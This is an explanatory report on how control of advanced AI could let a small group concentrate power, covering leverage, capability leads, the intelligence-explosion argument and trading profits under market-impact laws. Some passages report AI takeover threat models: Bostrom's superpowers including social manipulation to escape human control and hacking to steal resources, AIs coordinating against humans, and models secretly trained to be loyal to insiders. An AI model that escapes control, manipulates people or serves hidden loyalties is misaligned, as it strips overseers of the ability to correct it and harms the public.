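# How Advanced AI Could Concentrate Power: Trading, Hacking, Forecasting and Automated Labour

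## What it would mean for AI to concentrate power

Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people come to decide what happens to everyone else. Highly capable artificial intelligence could cause this if a single company, government or small circle of people controlled systems that nobody else could match, and used them to get its way. In this report, "the leading group" means whoever controls the most capable AI. The concern would remain even if engineers learned to make AI do exactly what its owners want, because it is about what people might do with AI that obeys them.

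The leading group might gain its advantage in four ways. An AI that predicted prices better than every other trader might earn its owner trillions of dollars, compared with the billions that successful hedge funds earn. A state whose AI found software flaws faster than anyone could fix them might disable another state's weapons in an afternoon. A negotiator with better forecasts could know before the talks began how much the other side would concede. And a few dozen people with an automated workforce might carry out a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build an atomic bomb, which employed 130,000 people at its peak.

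A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training one takes a great deal of compute, meaning chips and the time spent running them. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile by Rose Hadshar for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites an estimate of $480 million for training Grok-4, the most expensive model up to then. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a bank account. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download and run. Others keep the parameters on their own machines and sell access, which they can withdraw. Running a model also takes compute, so even with an open-weight model, the owner of a large data centre can run far more agents than the owner of one chip.

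### Power, leverage and domination

Theorists disagree about what power is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes one long-running dispute between people who define it as an ability to do something and people who define it as getting others to do what you want. Thomas Hobbes defined power as a person's present means to some future good, while the sociologist Max Weber defined it as the probability that someone can carry out their own will despite resistance. A farmer who buys a tractor gains power *to* plough, but gains power *over* the neighbours only if they have no tractor and need to borrow the farmer's.

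Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), combine both ideas in one definition: the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, including over the resistance of others. This works for a catalogue of risks, but it obscures the disputed step. Few people doubt that AI increases what its owners can do, but it is much harder to show that anyone else then has to obey them.

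Leverage is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, by offering, withholding or threatening something. A supplier's leverage depends on the customer's next-best option. Suppose a hospital saves $10 million a year with the leading group's AI and would save $9 million with a rival's. Ignoring the cost of switching, the leading group could extract concessions worth about $1 million a year by threatening to cut the hospital off. If there were no rival, the same threat could extract $10 million a year.

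Deception works differently because the victim never learns that there was anything to refuse. Hadshar gives the example of an invented company, Apex AI, whose systems provide a government council with data analysis, security and advice. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models forecast a collapse, and the proposal fails. Cases like this count as power over others, but not as leverage, because nobody is threatened.

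Concentration is relative, so a few people can come to make a larger share of decisions even while everyone's abilities grow. It could also go much further than it has so far. By Hadshar's figures, no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output. Walmart, which has the largest revenue, is at about 0.6 per cent, and that overstates its share because revenue includes what it pays its suppliers. Stead and Hobbs call concentration "extreme" only when a small group uses AI to acquire power, severely disempowers a majority of people with it, and entrenches the result so that nobody can contest or reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish that there will be a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available corrections fail.

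The most extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The online reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this depends on the holder's surroundings, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. Dominating the world may also be harder than destroying it, since a group able to destroy it may be unable to survive retaliation.

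The American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945 is a good test of whether a powerful technology lets those who control it dominate the world. Readers of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued about it in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One thought the United States could have achieved world dominance by bombing. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Grace added that even if the country could have done it, any small group inside the country would have found it hard. Such a group would have needed bomber crews, who might have refused to take part.

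### Where the four channels fit

The sociologist Michael Mann traced social power to four sources: ideological, economic, military and political. Domhoff's *The Four Networks Theory of Power* describes them as overlapping networks of organisations. Churches and similar bodies hold ideological power by supplying meaning and norms. Economic organisations extract, make and distribute goods. Military power is organised physical violence, and political power is a state's regulation of its territory. Mann separates military from political power partly because most states in history have not controlled every armed force on their land, and partly because generals sometimes overthrow governments.

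None of the four kinds of power is more basic than the others, and one kind can turn into another, as when money pays for an election campaign. Domhoff compares power in this respect to energy in physics. The comparison is imperfect because the total amount of energy stays the same when it changes form, whereas someone can spend a fortune on influence and gain none.

Trading profits are economic power until their owner spends them. Hacking is closest to military power, but under Mann's definition a break-in counts as military power only if the intruder disables weapons or takes them over. Stolen money is economic power. Forecasting fits none of Mann's four types of power but improves decisions in all of them, so it mainly helps people who already have resources to use, such as money, troops or votes. Automated labour starts out as economic power but could spread furthest into the other types,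 because armies, ministries and churches also consist of people doing jobs. Writers on AI-enabled coups fear AI taking over soldiers' jobs.

### From "cognitive superpowers" to obedient workforces

Bostrom was thinking about an AI that wants to take over the world by itself. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives six "cognitive superpowers" that would help it:

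- intelligence amplification, for improving itself;
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control;
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure;
- technology research, for weapons, surveillance and space transport;
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the takeover.

Bostrom's list of superpowers includes hacking. It also covers trading and automated labour, under economic productivity, and forecasting, as part of strategizing. But Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

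The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a comparable gain in power. Most of the growth in brain size during the evolution of humans came before larger brains gave our ancestors much power over nature. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but does not control it, and Davis suggested that a superintelligence might relate to people in the same way.

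In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a later post on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumed AI no more capable than a person at remote work and estimated how many copies could run. Because training a model takes far more compute than running it, whoever trained the first such system could reuse the training hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5 or 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. That figure comes from a speculative model of computing costs around 2036 and deserves little trust, but the argument only requires that training continue to take much more compute than running.

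Karnofsky and Bostrom described AI acting for itself, while Hadshar's profile describes people using AI to gain power. Large undertakings now require large workforces (Amazon alone takes 1.5 million people to run), and someone has to convince those people that the undertaking is at least acceptable. AI workers would remove the need to employ and persuade so many people. Hadshar says this would give the AI's owners "the power to get stuff done", which they could turn into political power in three ways: seizing existing institutions, growing rich enough to influence or bypass them, and interfering with other people's ability to understand events and organise.

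Hadshar concedes that no clean line separates power held by AI from power held by its owners, since many scenarios involve some of both. But the distinction affects how well a common objection to stories of AI takeover holds up. The objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so none can overpower the rest. Karnofsky replied that this balance protects nobody if the AIs coordinate with one another against humans. That reply doesn't apply to obedient AIs, because each works for its own side. Anyone who fears the leading group must then show that its rivals have worse AI or less of it.

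Replacing staff with obedient AI removes a check on an organisation's leaders, because human subordinates can leak, stall or resign. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes an agent with no ambition of its own as a perfect instrument for whoever controls its objectives and permissions. Developers can train models to refuse some orders, and *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how readily language models help users who seek to shift power, notes that Anthropic's policies prohibit helping with illegitimate concentration of power. Such a rule restrains the developer less than its customers, because the developer can rewrite it.

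### The five premises

For any of the four channels to concentrate power, five things have to be true.

1. The AI is good enough. It must outdo the traders, security teams, analysts or workers, with their existing software, that it competes against.
2. Rivals lack its equal, and go on lacking it for long enough to matter.
3. There is much to win. A perfect trader gains little in a market with little money to take.
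4. The winnings become control over others. Money, stolen files or cheap labour must give the leading group some hold on people who would rather refuse.
5. Others fail to stop it, whether by law, by force, by refusing to deal or by changing the rules.

A channel needs all five premises to hold, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The chances have to be conditional because the premises are connected. For example, rivals with worse AI will also be worse at noticing what the leading group is doing. But greater success may also provoke more resistance. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader imagined a trading AI that had gathered a large part of the world's wealth, and another replied that the world would close its stock markets before it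 would tolerate this.

### Trillionaires, suppliers and the East India Company

A company can dominate its market, with a superior product, weak competitors and large profits, without being able to command anyone. Discussions of AI often treat market dominance and power over people as the same thing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, has a single category for "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and one expert cited as evidence that the ten largest companies make up 38 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. That figure measures what investors will pay for shares. Customers can still leave those companies, and legislatures can still tax them.

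Great personal wealth raises the same difficulty. In June 2026 the flotation of the rocket company SpaceX made Elon Musk the first person worth more than $1 trillion. Mawson (2026), in *Musk is world's first trillionaire as SpaceX surges*, found that his fortune exceeded the annual output of 176 countries, including the Netherlands. But this compares a stock of wealth with a yearly flow of output, and Musk could hardly sell so many shares without lowering their price. The Netherlands also has courts, tax collectors and an army. Musk has leverage over people who want jobs, donations or rocket launches, but he could not stop a determined state from taking his shares. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued more generally in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* that an economically dominant firm is more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start stealing the world's resources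 without serious repercussions.

Nvidia comes closer to having leverage over others. Stead and Hobbs report that its chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Buyers have poor alternatives, so a threat to withhold chips could sway them. Yet in 2022 the United States government barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, and Nvidia designed weaker ones for that market. The government had taken over some of Nvidia's leverage. Hadshar warns that closer government oversight of AI developers might likewise make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so.

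The East India Company went much further, turning economic power into military and political power. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 as a trading business with a monopoly on English commerce with Asia. In 1757 its private army defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, helped by a Bengali commander who had agreed to change sides, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company used the taxes to pay soldiers, about 200,000 of them by the early nineteenth century, who conquered more land to tax. Unlike ordinary customers, the people of Bengal could not choose to deal with someone else. Under British law it was still a company, with shareholders and a charter that Parliament could amend. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773, placed it under a government board in 1784, and ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813. The Crown took over its territories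 in 1858, a century after Plassey.

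## How big a lead one group would need, and how long leads last

All four channels depend on rivals lacking AI as good as the leading group's for long enough to matter. Suppose every company, government and household received the same superhuman model at the same time. The model estimates that a share trading at $100 is worth $105. A lone owner could have bought quietly at close to $100, but now thousands of people bid at once, and the price reaches $105 before most of them have bought anything. A bank's engineers find the flaws in its software at about the same time as thieves do. Two negotiators each know how little the other would settle for. A firm with automated accountants has to cut its prices because its competitors have them too. People might be much richer than they are today, but the model would give few of them any power over the others.

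People with the same model would still not be equal, since those with more chips could run more copies and those with more money could act on more of its advice. Some dangers also depend on the model's absolute capability. If it could design a pandemic virus, a single malicious user would be a threat however many other people had the model. But the ability to make people obey, rather than kill them, depends most on the gap between the leading group and everyone else.

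How long a lead has to last depends on what the group does with it. A trader can profit from a better forecast within minutes. A hacker may need weeks to work through a government's networks, and a company that designs a better missile may need years to build enough of them. A six-month lead would be plenty for the trader but of little use to the missile-maker, unless the AI also sped up construction. Testing and deploying a new model also use up part of the lead. But the group can keep the money it makes after rivals catch up, so even a short lead could have lasting effects.

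### The gaps in late 2026

The leading companies' models are close in capability. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many separate tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Google's Gemini 4 Argon behind them, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The order was different on an index of practical tasks in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, where the Google model scored 68.9 per cent that month and GPT-6 Astra 63.1 per cent.

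Open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days they took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026 the best, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag is longer in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. A group that hoped to exploit its lead by hacking might therefore have about twice as long as the 93-day figure suggests.

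These comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published charts of the company's progress that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. OpenAI had disclosed an unreleased November model two weeks earlier. If a company uses each new model internally for two months before selling it, while its competitors release theirs at once, competitors who seem to be three months behind are really five months behind.

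A lead in capability is harder to measure than a lead in time. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no unit like the degree Celsius, which represents the same difference anywhere on its scale. A five-point difference between two models might be trivial or enormous. Counting the days until one model reaches another's score avoids some of this problem, but it doesn't measure what the leader could do in those days that nobody else could.

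### What closes a gap and what widens it

One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This lets it skip much of the search for methods and data that made the stronger model good. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

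If the official is right, a crackdown should widen the gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that restrictions on distillation, together with American export controls on chips, could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. A company can also completely protect a model from distillation by not letting outsiders use it, but then it earns nothing from selling access.

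Competitors can learn a company's methods even when they don't have its models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model trained through trial and reward to work through a problem at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable open-weight model and described how it had trained it. Staff also take methods with them when they move. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the two companies now share first place on Epoch AI's index.

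Theft could close a gap overnight, because a model's parameters are a file that a thief can copy without knowing how to produce it. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and would fall behind again unless they kept stealing. Theft also helped the Soviet Union catch up on the atomic bomb, though more slowly. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the Soviets details of the American plutonium bomb, and they tested a close copy in 1949, four years after the first American test.

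Compute and secrecy can widen a lead. The company with the most chips can run more experiments, train larger models and put more copies to work. It can also hide what it learns. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities, examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but kept the right to redact the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative. Anthropic told them it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's conclusions to judge the size of Anthropic's lead.

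### The intelligence-explosion argument

The largest leads that people imagine come from AI that improves AI. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which each improvement speeds up the search for the next. As an argument about power, it has five steps:

1. AI takes over most of the work of improving AI software.
2. Better software lets the same chips do more research, or better research.
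3. The extra research produces improvements faster than improvements become harder to find.
4. Shortages of chips, data or time for experiments don't stop the loop.
5. The first group to start the loop keeps its discoveries from everyone else.

Economists and forecasters often express the third step with a number called *r*. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes the usual way to estimate it, which is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If *r* is 2, doubling the total research effort leads to two doublings of software efficiency. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling efficiency also doubles research effort. In the simplest version of this model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so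 progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With *r* at 2, the factor is about 0.71, so if the first doubling takes six months, the second takes a little over four and the third takes three. With *r* at 0.5, the factor is 2, and the three doublings take six months, twelve months and two years.

Estimates of *r* based on past growth may be too high. Some innovations help far more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of their apparent benefit has come from the compute that companies add every year, and it would be missing in an explosion on fixed hardware. Davidson accepts this objection but thinks it makes little difference, because he guesses that companies compare each new model with a recent predecessor, and compute grows only modestly between the two. In an example with invented numbers, correcting for the added compute lowers a year's efficiency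 gain from about threefold to 2.5-fold. He asks companies to publish data that would show how large the effect is.

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that the loop of AI speeding up AI development may have begun. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

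Doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require a much larger gain in each researcher's productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that capabilities grow partly through added compute, which AI assistance doesn't speed up, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the total pace. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so the required productivity gain is four to ninefold. Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold because the easiest discoveries have already been made. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, but both figures are rough.

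The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives a less dramatic explanation for Anthropic's acceleration in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, when AI agents were too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's acceleration looks similar and came about a year later. It could be the same one-off gain, in which case Anthropic was catching up with a known method and no feedback loop is needed to explain it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers some support for this explanation, since it found faster progress on three of four measures and credited reasoning models. METR's redacted evidence might rule the explanation out, but outsiders cannot check. A second acceleration at a company that already uses reasoning training would be much stronger evidence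 of a loop.

A more direct test is whether AI can do the thinking part of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. Each decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent did the programming. They had up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. If a model needed 20 hours to reach a score that took the best expert 40, its "compute multiplier" was 2.

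Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into an existing forecasting model, the estimated chance that improving research judgement alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation.

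Other results from the same experiment are less favourable to the argument. The quality of the models' final solutions, ignoring how quickly they reached them, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. None of the 540 solutions Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, although none of the human ones did either. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, as it is often hidden in real research, the multipliers fell by about half, though with so few tasks that could be chance.

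The tasks also gave models a problem to solve, and models are worse at choosing one themselves. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) had six models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what scientists published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The comparison partly measures resemblance to human work, since a good idea that no human pursued would score badly. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time. Human researchers would agree about 77 per cent of the time, and random guessing would give 50 per cent.

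A shortage of chips might still stop the loop. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders had assumed. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a reasonable rate for an H100, about 30,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. This supports the claim that better ideas can raise capabilities without ever-larger training runs. But a company also needs compute for experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

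Training that takes little compute also undermines the fifth step, because a rival who learns the methods needs fewer chips to use them. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that this would defeat international agreements that rely on inspecting large computing clusters. A reply there noted that Kaplan's figure covers "most" models, so the strongest may have used more.

### From months to a capability ratio

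A lead of a given number of months is worth more when progress is fast. If capability doubles every *D* months, a group that is *L* months ahead of its rivals has 2^(L/D) times their capability. TasteVal's two doubling times, 14 months and three months, can represent slow and fast progress.

| Lead | Ratio if capability doubles every 14 months | Ratio if it doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.16 | 2 |
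| 6 months | 1.35 | 4 |
| 9 months | 1.56 | 8 |
| 12 months | 1.81 | 16 |

The three-month row roughly matches the lag that Raschka measured for the best open-weight model. At the slow rate, a pursuer could nearly make up for that lag with 16 per cent more chips. At the fast rate, it would need twice as many chips, and even that might not be enough, because extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't let them learn from each result sooner.

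These ratios measure efficiency at designing experiments, and nobody knows how they translate into trading profits or breached defences. A lead can also be large on one measure and small on another. With final results still doubling every 14.6 months, a group six months ahead would work four times as fast as its rivals but produce results only about a third better.

The table assumes that everyone improves at the same rate, but according to the intelligence-explosion argument, they might not. Suppose two companies start level, and one begins to double its capability every three months while the other continues to double every 14. After a year the first has 16 times its original capability and the second 1.8 times, a ratio of nearly 9. At its old pace, the second company would need another 44 months to match the first's current level. A small lead can become very large this way, but only if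 the first company prevents distillation, theft, copying and departures for the whole year.

### Who inside the company holds the lead

A company's lead is useful to the people who can give its best model instructions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, warns that chief executives or government officials could demand exclusive access to the strongest systems, citing security or productivity. The security argument would often be sound, since fewer users mean fewer chances of theft. But exclusive access would also leave fewer people able to notice what the model was doing, and someone might train it to be secretly loyal to them.

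Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows how one leading company divides formal control (Fortune, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a holding company, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though an amendment can change it.

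Public shareholders can therefore neither force Anthropic to take risks for profit nor restrain its founders. Restraining the founders is mainly the job of the board and the trust behind it. The trustees would need to know how executives were using unreleased models, and the right to choose directors doesn't by itself give them that information.

A board also needs people to carry out its decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. In that case the staff had more power than the directors, because the company was worth little without its employees. If AI did most of their work, staff could no longer save a popular executive from the board or stop a dangerous one.

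Outside inspectors could supply some of the missing information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. The company also proposes to publish how much of its research is done by AI and how it allocates compute. The compute data could be especially useful, because an executive who set thousands of agents to work on a private project would need chips to run them. But these measures are voluntary, and a company planning to abuse its lead would be the least likely to adopt them.

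### Sharing the best models

Forethought recommends going further and sharing capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has exclusive access. A legislature with the same model as the president could check the president's legal arguments, and a rival company could look for flaws that the leading group might exploit. This would move the world a little closer to the morning in the opening thought experiment when everyone has the same model, starting with the people best placed to resist the leading group.

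The main objection to sharing models is that it spreads dangerous capabilities. Suppose each organisation that holds a model has an independent 2 per cent chance per year of having it stolen. With ten holders, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A thief could then remove the model's refusals of harmful requests and use it to design weapons, and nobody could take it back. The same concern has led to restrictions on models that are good at hacking.

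The objection is strongest against handing over a model's parameters. The developer could instead let the other parties use the model on the developer's machines, where it can keep records and block dangerous requests. That greatly reduces the risk from theft, but it also lets the developer watch what its overseers ask and cut them off in a dispute, when they would need the model most. A contract or law forbidding the developer to cut them off would help, and so would running the shared copy in a secure data centre that neither side controls alone. Giving the model to a few well-protected holders with opposed interests would do much of what general release would to restrain a company's leaders, at far less risk.

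Leads could also shrink without anyone sharing anything. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only after learning to understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits are meant to improve safety, but companies waiting at one would give those behind them time to catch up. Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out that this one does not cover the second stage, in which models learn through trial and reward to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stop at the limit and still extend its lead through second-stage training.

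## How much money superior trading could take from markets

Trading needs the shortest lead of the four channels. In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, argued in a short social media post that the first company to build a superhuman AI would keep it secret for as long as it could. He wrote that financial markets would "almost by definition" be the easiest way to make money fast from such a system, and would beat "charging for API access" (letting customers use the model over the internet for a fee) (quoted in gentic.news, *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret*, 2026).

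The argument has four steps:

1. The AI forecasts prices better than the people and programs that now set them.
2. No competitor has an equally good forecaster.
3. Markets contain enough money for the best forecaster to earn more by trading than by selling access.
4. The company can hide what it is doing.

A superhuman AI could be cleverer than any trader and still fail to beat the market, because a market price combines the judgements of thousands of traders, many with fast software and private data. Some prices also depend on things that no amount of intelligence can reveal, such as a verdict that a judge has not yet reached. If the AI does forecast better and rivals have nothing like it, the argument that trading could concentrate power depends on how much money there is to win.

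A company could sell access to last year's model while trading with this year's. Trading businesses also don't always keep their models secret. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer owns DeepSeek, which published its reasoning model for anyone to download. This is weak evidence against Mollick, since the model was not a superhuman trader.

### Who pays for trading profits

When a company grows, all its shareholders gain without anyone else losing money. A trader who wants to do better than that has to take the difference from someone else. If the trader pays $100 for a share worth $105, the seller gives up $5.

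In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, describes two ways to find such trades. A value trader looks for facts about companies and economies that prices do not yet reflect. A flow trader predicts what other people will have to buy or sell. If a pension fund must sell shares by Friday to raise cash, a flow trader who expects the sale can sell the same shares first and buy them back at a lower price, without knowing anything about the company. This can push the price further from its fair value.

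Traders who lose to better traders eventually stop. Early in his career, Hall raced other people to trade on American employment figures as soon as they came out. Machines now do this so quickly that, he says, no sensible human expects to profit from it. Investors move their money to whoever performs best, so a superhuman trader would first take its rivals' profits and then drive them out of business. Its profits would then depend on those who trade for reasons other than beating the market, such as pension funds that need cash and airlines that want to lock in fuel prices. They accept a small loss as they would an insurance premium, but they would trade less if the losses grew.

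Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) showed that prices cannot become so accurate that traders have nothing left to find, as long as information costs money. If prices reflected all information, someone who had paid for research would do no better than someone who just looked at the price, so nobody would pay for it. But if nobody did research, prices would contain no information, and the first person to do some would profit.

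Their solution is a market in which prices reveal only part of what researchers know. An asset's return has two parts, θ and ε. A trader can learn θ by paying a cost *c*, and nobody can learn ε. The supply of the asset also varies at random, so people who haven't paid cannot tell whether a high price means good news or short supply. Traders go on buying information until those who buy it are no better off than those who don't. At that point,

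1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and θ, so the left side is the share of available information that is not reflected in the price. *a* measures traders' dislike of risk, and *n* is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If *ac* is 0.05 and *n* is 1, this share is 10.5 per cent. Halving *c*, the cost of information, lowers it to 5.1 per cent. Giving everyone cheap AI analysts would therefore leave less information for traders to find that the price does not already reflect.

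The model assumes that anybody can pay *c* and become informed, but nobody else can buy the leading group's forecasts, so newcomers do not compete its profits away. Some profit might remain even after rivals catch up. Goldstein (2026) reports simulations in which AI speculators learned to trade less aggressively against one another and kept excess profits. But Grossman and Stiglitz also assume that each trader is too small to move the price, which would not be true of a group trying to earn billions.

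### The square-root law

Someone who wants to buy a large amount of a share usually splits the order into many small ones. The purchases use up the cheapest offers, and the price climbs as the order proceeds. On average, the climb follows the square-root law of market impact:

I = Yσ√(Q/V)

- *I* is the change in price by the end of the order, as a fraction of the starting price.
- *Y* is a constant, usually not far from 1.
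- *σ* is the daily volatility, meaning the standard deviation of the price change over a day.
- *Q* is the size of the whole order.
- *V* is the total amount traded in a day.

An order four times as large moves the price twice as far. Spreading the order over more days does not reduce the price move, at least in the formula, because over four days volatility doubles and volume quadruples, and the two changes cancel out.

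The best evidence for the law comes from Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, who used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They estimated the exponent, which should be one half if the law is right, separately in 2,299 datasets on heavily traded shares. The average was 0.489, or 0.500 after they corrected a small bias in their method, and the estimates varied between shares by about as much as chance would produce. The average value of *Y* was 0.84. They found no sign of the predictable differences in the exponent between shares that two older theories implied.

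The law also seems to hold elsewhere. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found that it fitted 178 days of trading in Apple shares much better than a straight line did. *Y* was 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) reports the same pattern in European index futures across a ten-thousandfold range of order sizes. Both studies reconstructed large orders from anonymous data, so the Tokyo records, which identify accounts, are stronger evidence.

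The Tokyo data suggest that even a superhuman trader would find it hard to avoid this cost by disguising its orders. For *The "double" square-root law* (2025), researchers scrambled the traders' identities and assembled artificial large orders from the results. These orders followed the same law, although no single buyer had planned them. Prices seem to respond to the buying itself, whatever the buyer knows, so an AI would pay about as much as a badly informed investor placing the same order.

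Researchers disagree about why the law holds. One theory derives it from the random movement of prices, but *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) objects that this doesn't explain why buying pushes the price up rather than down. Without an agreed explanation, nobody can be sure the law would hold for a trader much larger than any today.

### The best size for a trade

Suppose that $1 billion of a company's shares change hands each day, that their daily volatility is 2 per cent, and that *Y* is 1. The AI has an edge of 0.5 per cent. An edge is the expected profit on a trade, as a share of its size, before the trade moves the price. The price also follows a square root while the order is in progress, so on average the AI pays two thirds of the final price increase. If *E* is the edge, the expected profit is

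EQ − ⅔YσQ√(Q/V)

| Size of trade | Gain before impact | Cost of impact | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $50,000 | $13,000 | $37,000 |
| $62.5 million | $312,500 | $208,300 | $104,200 |
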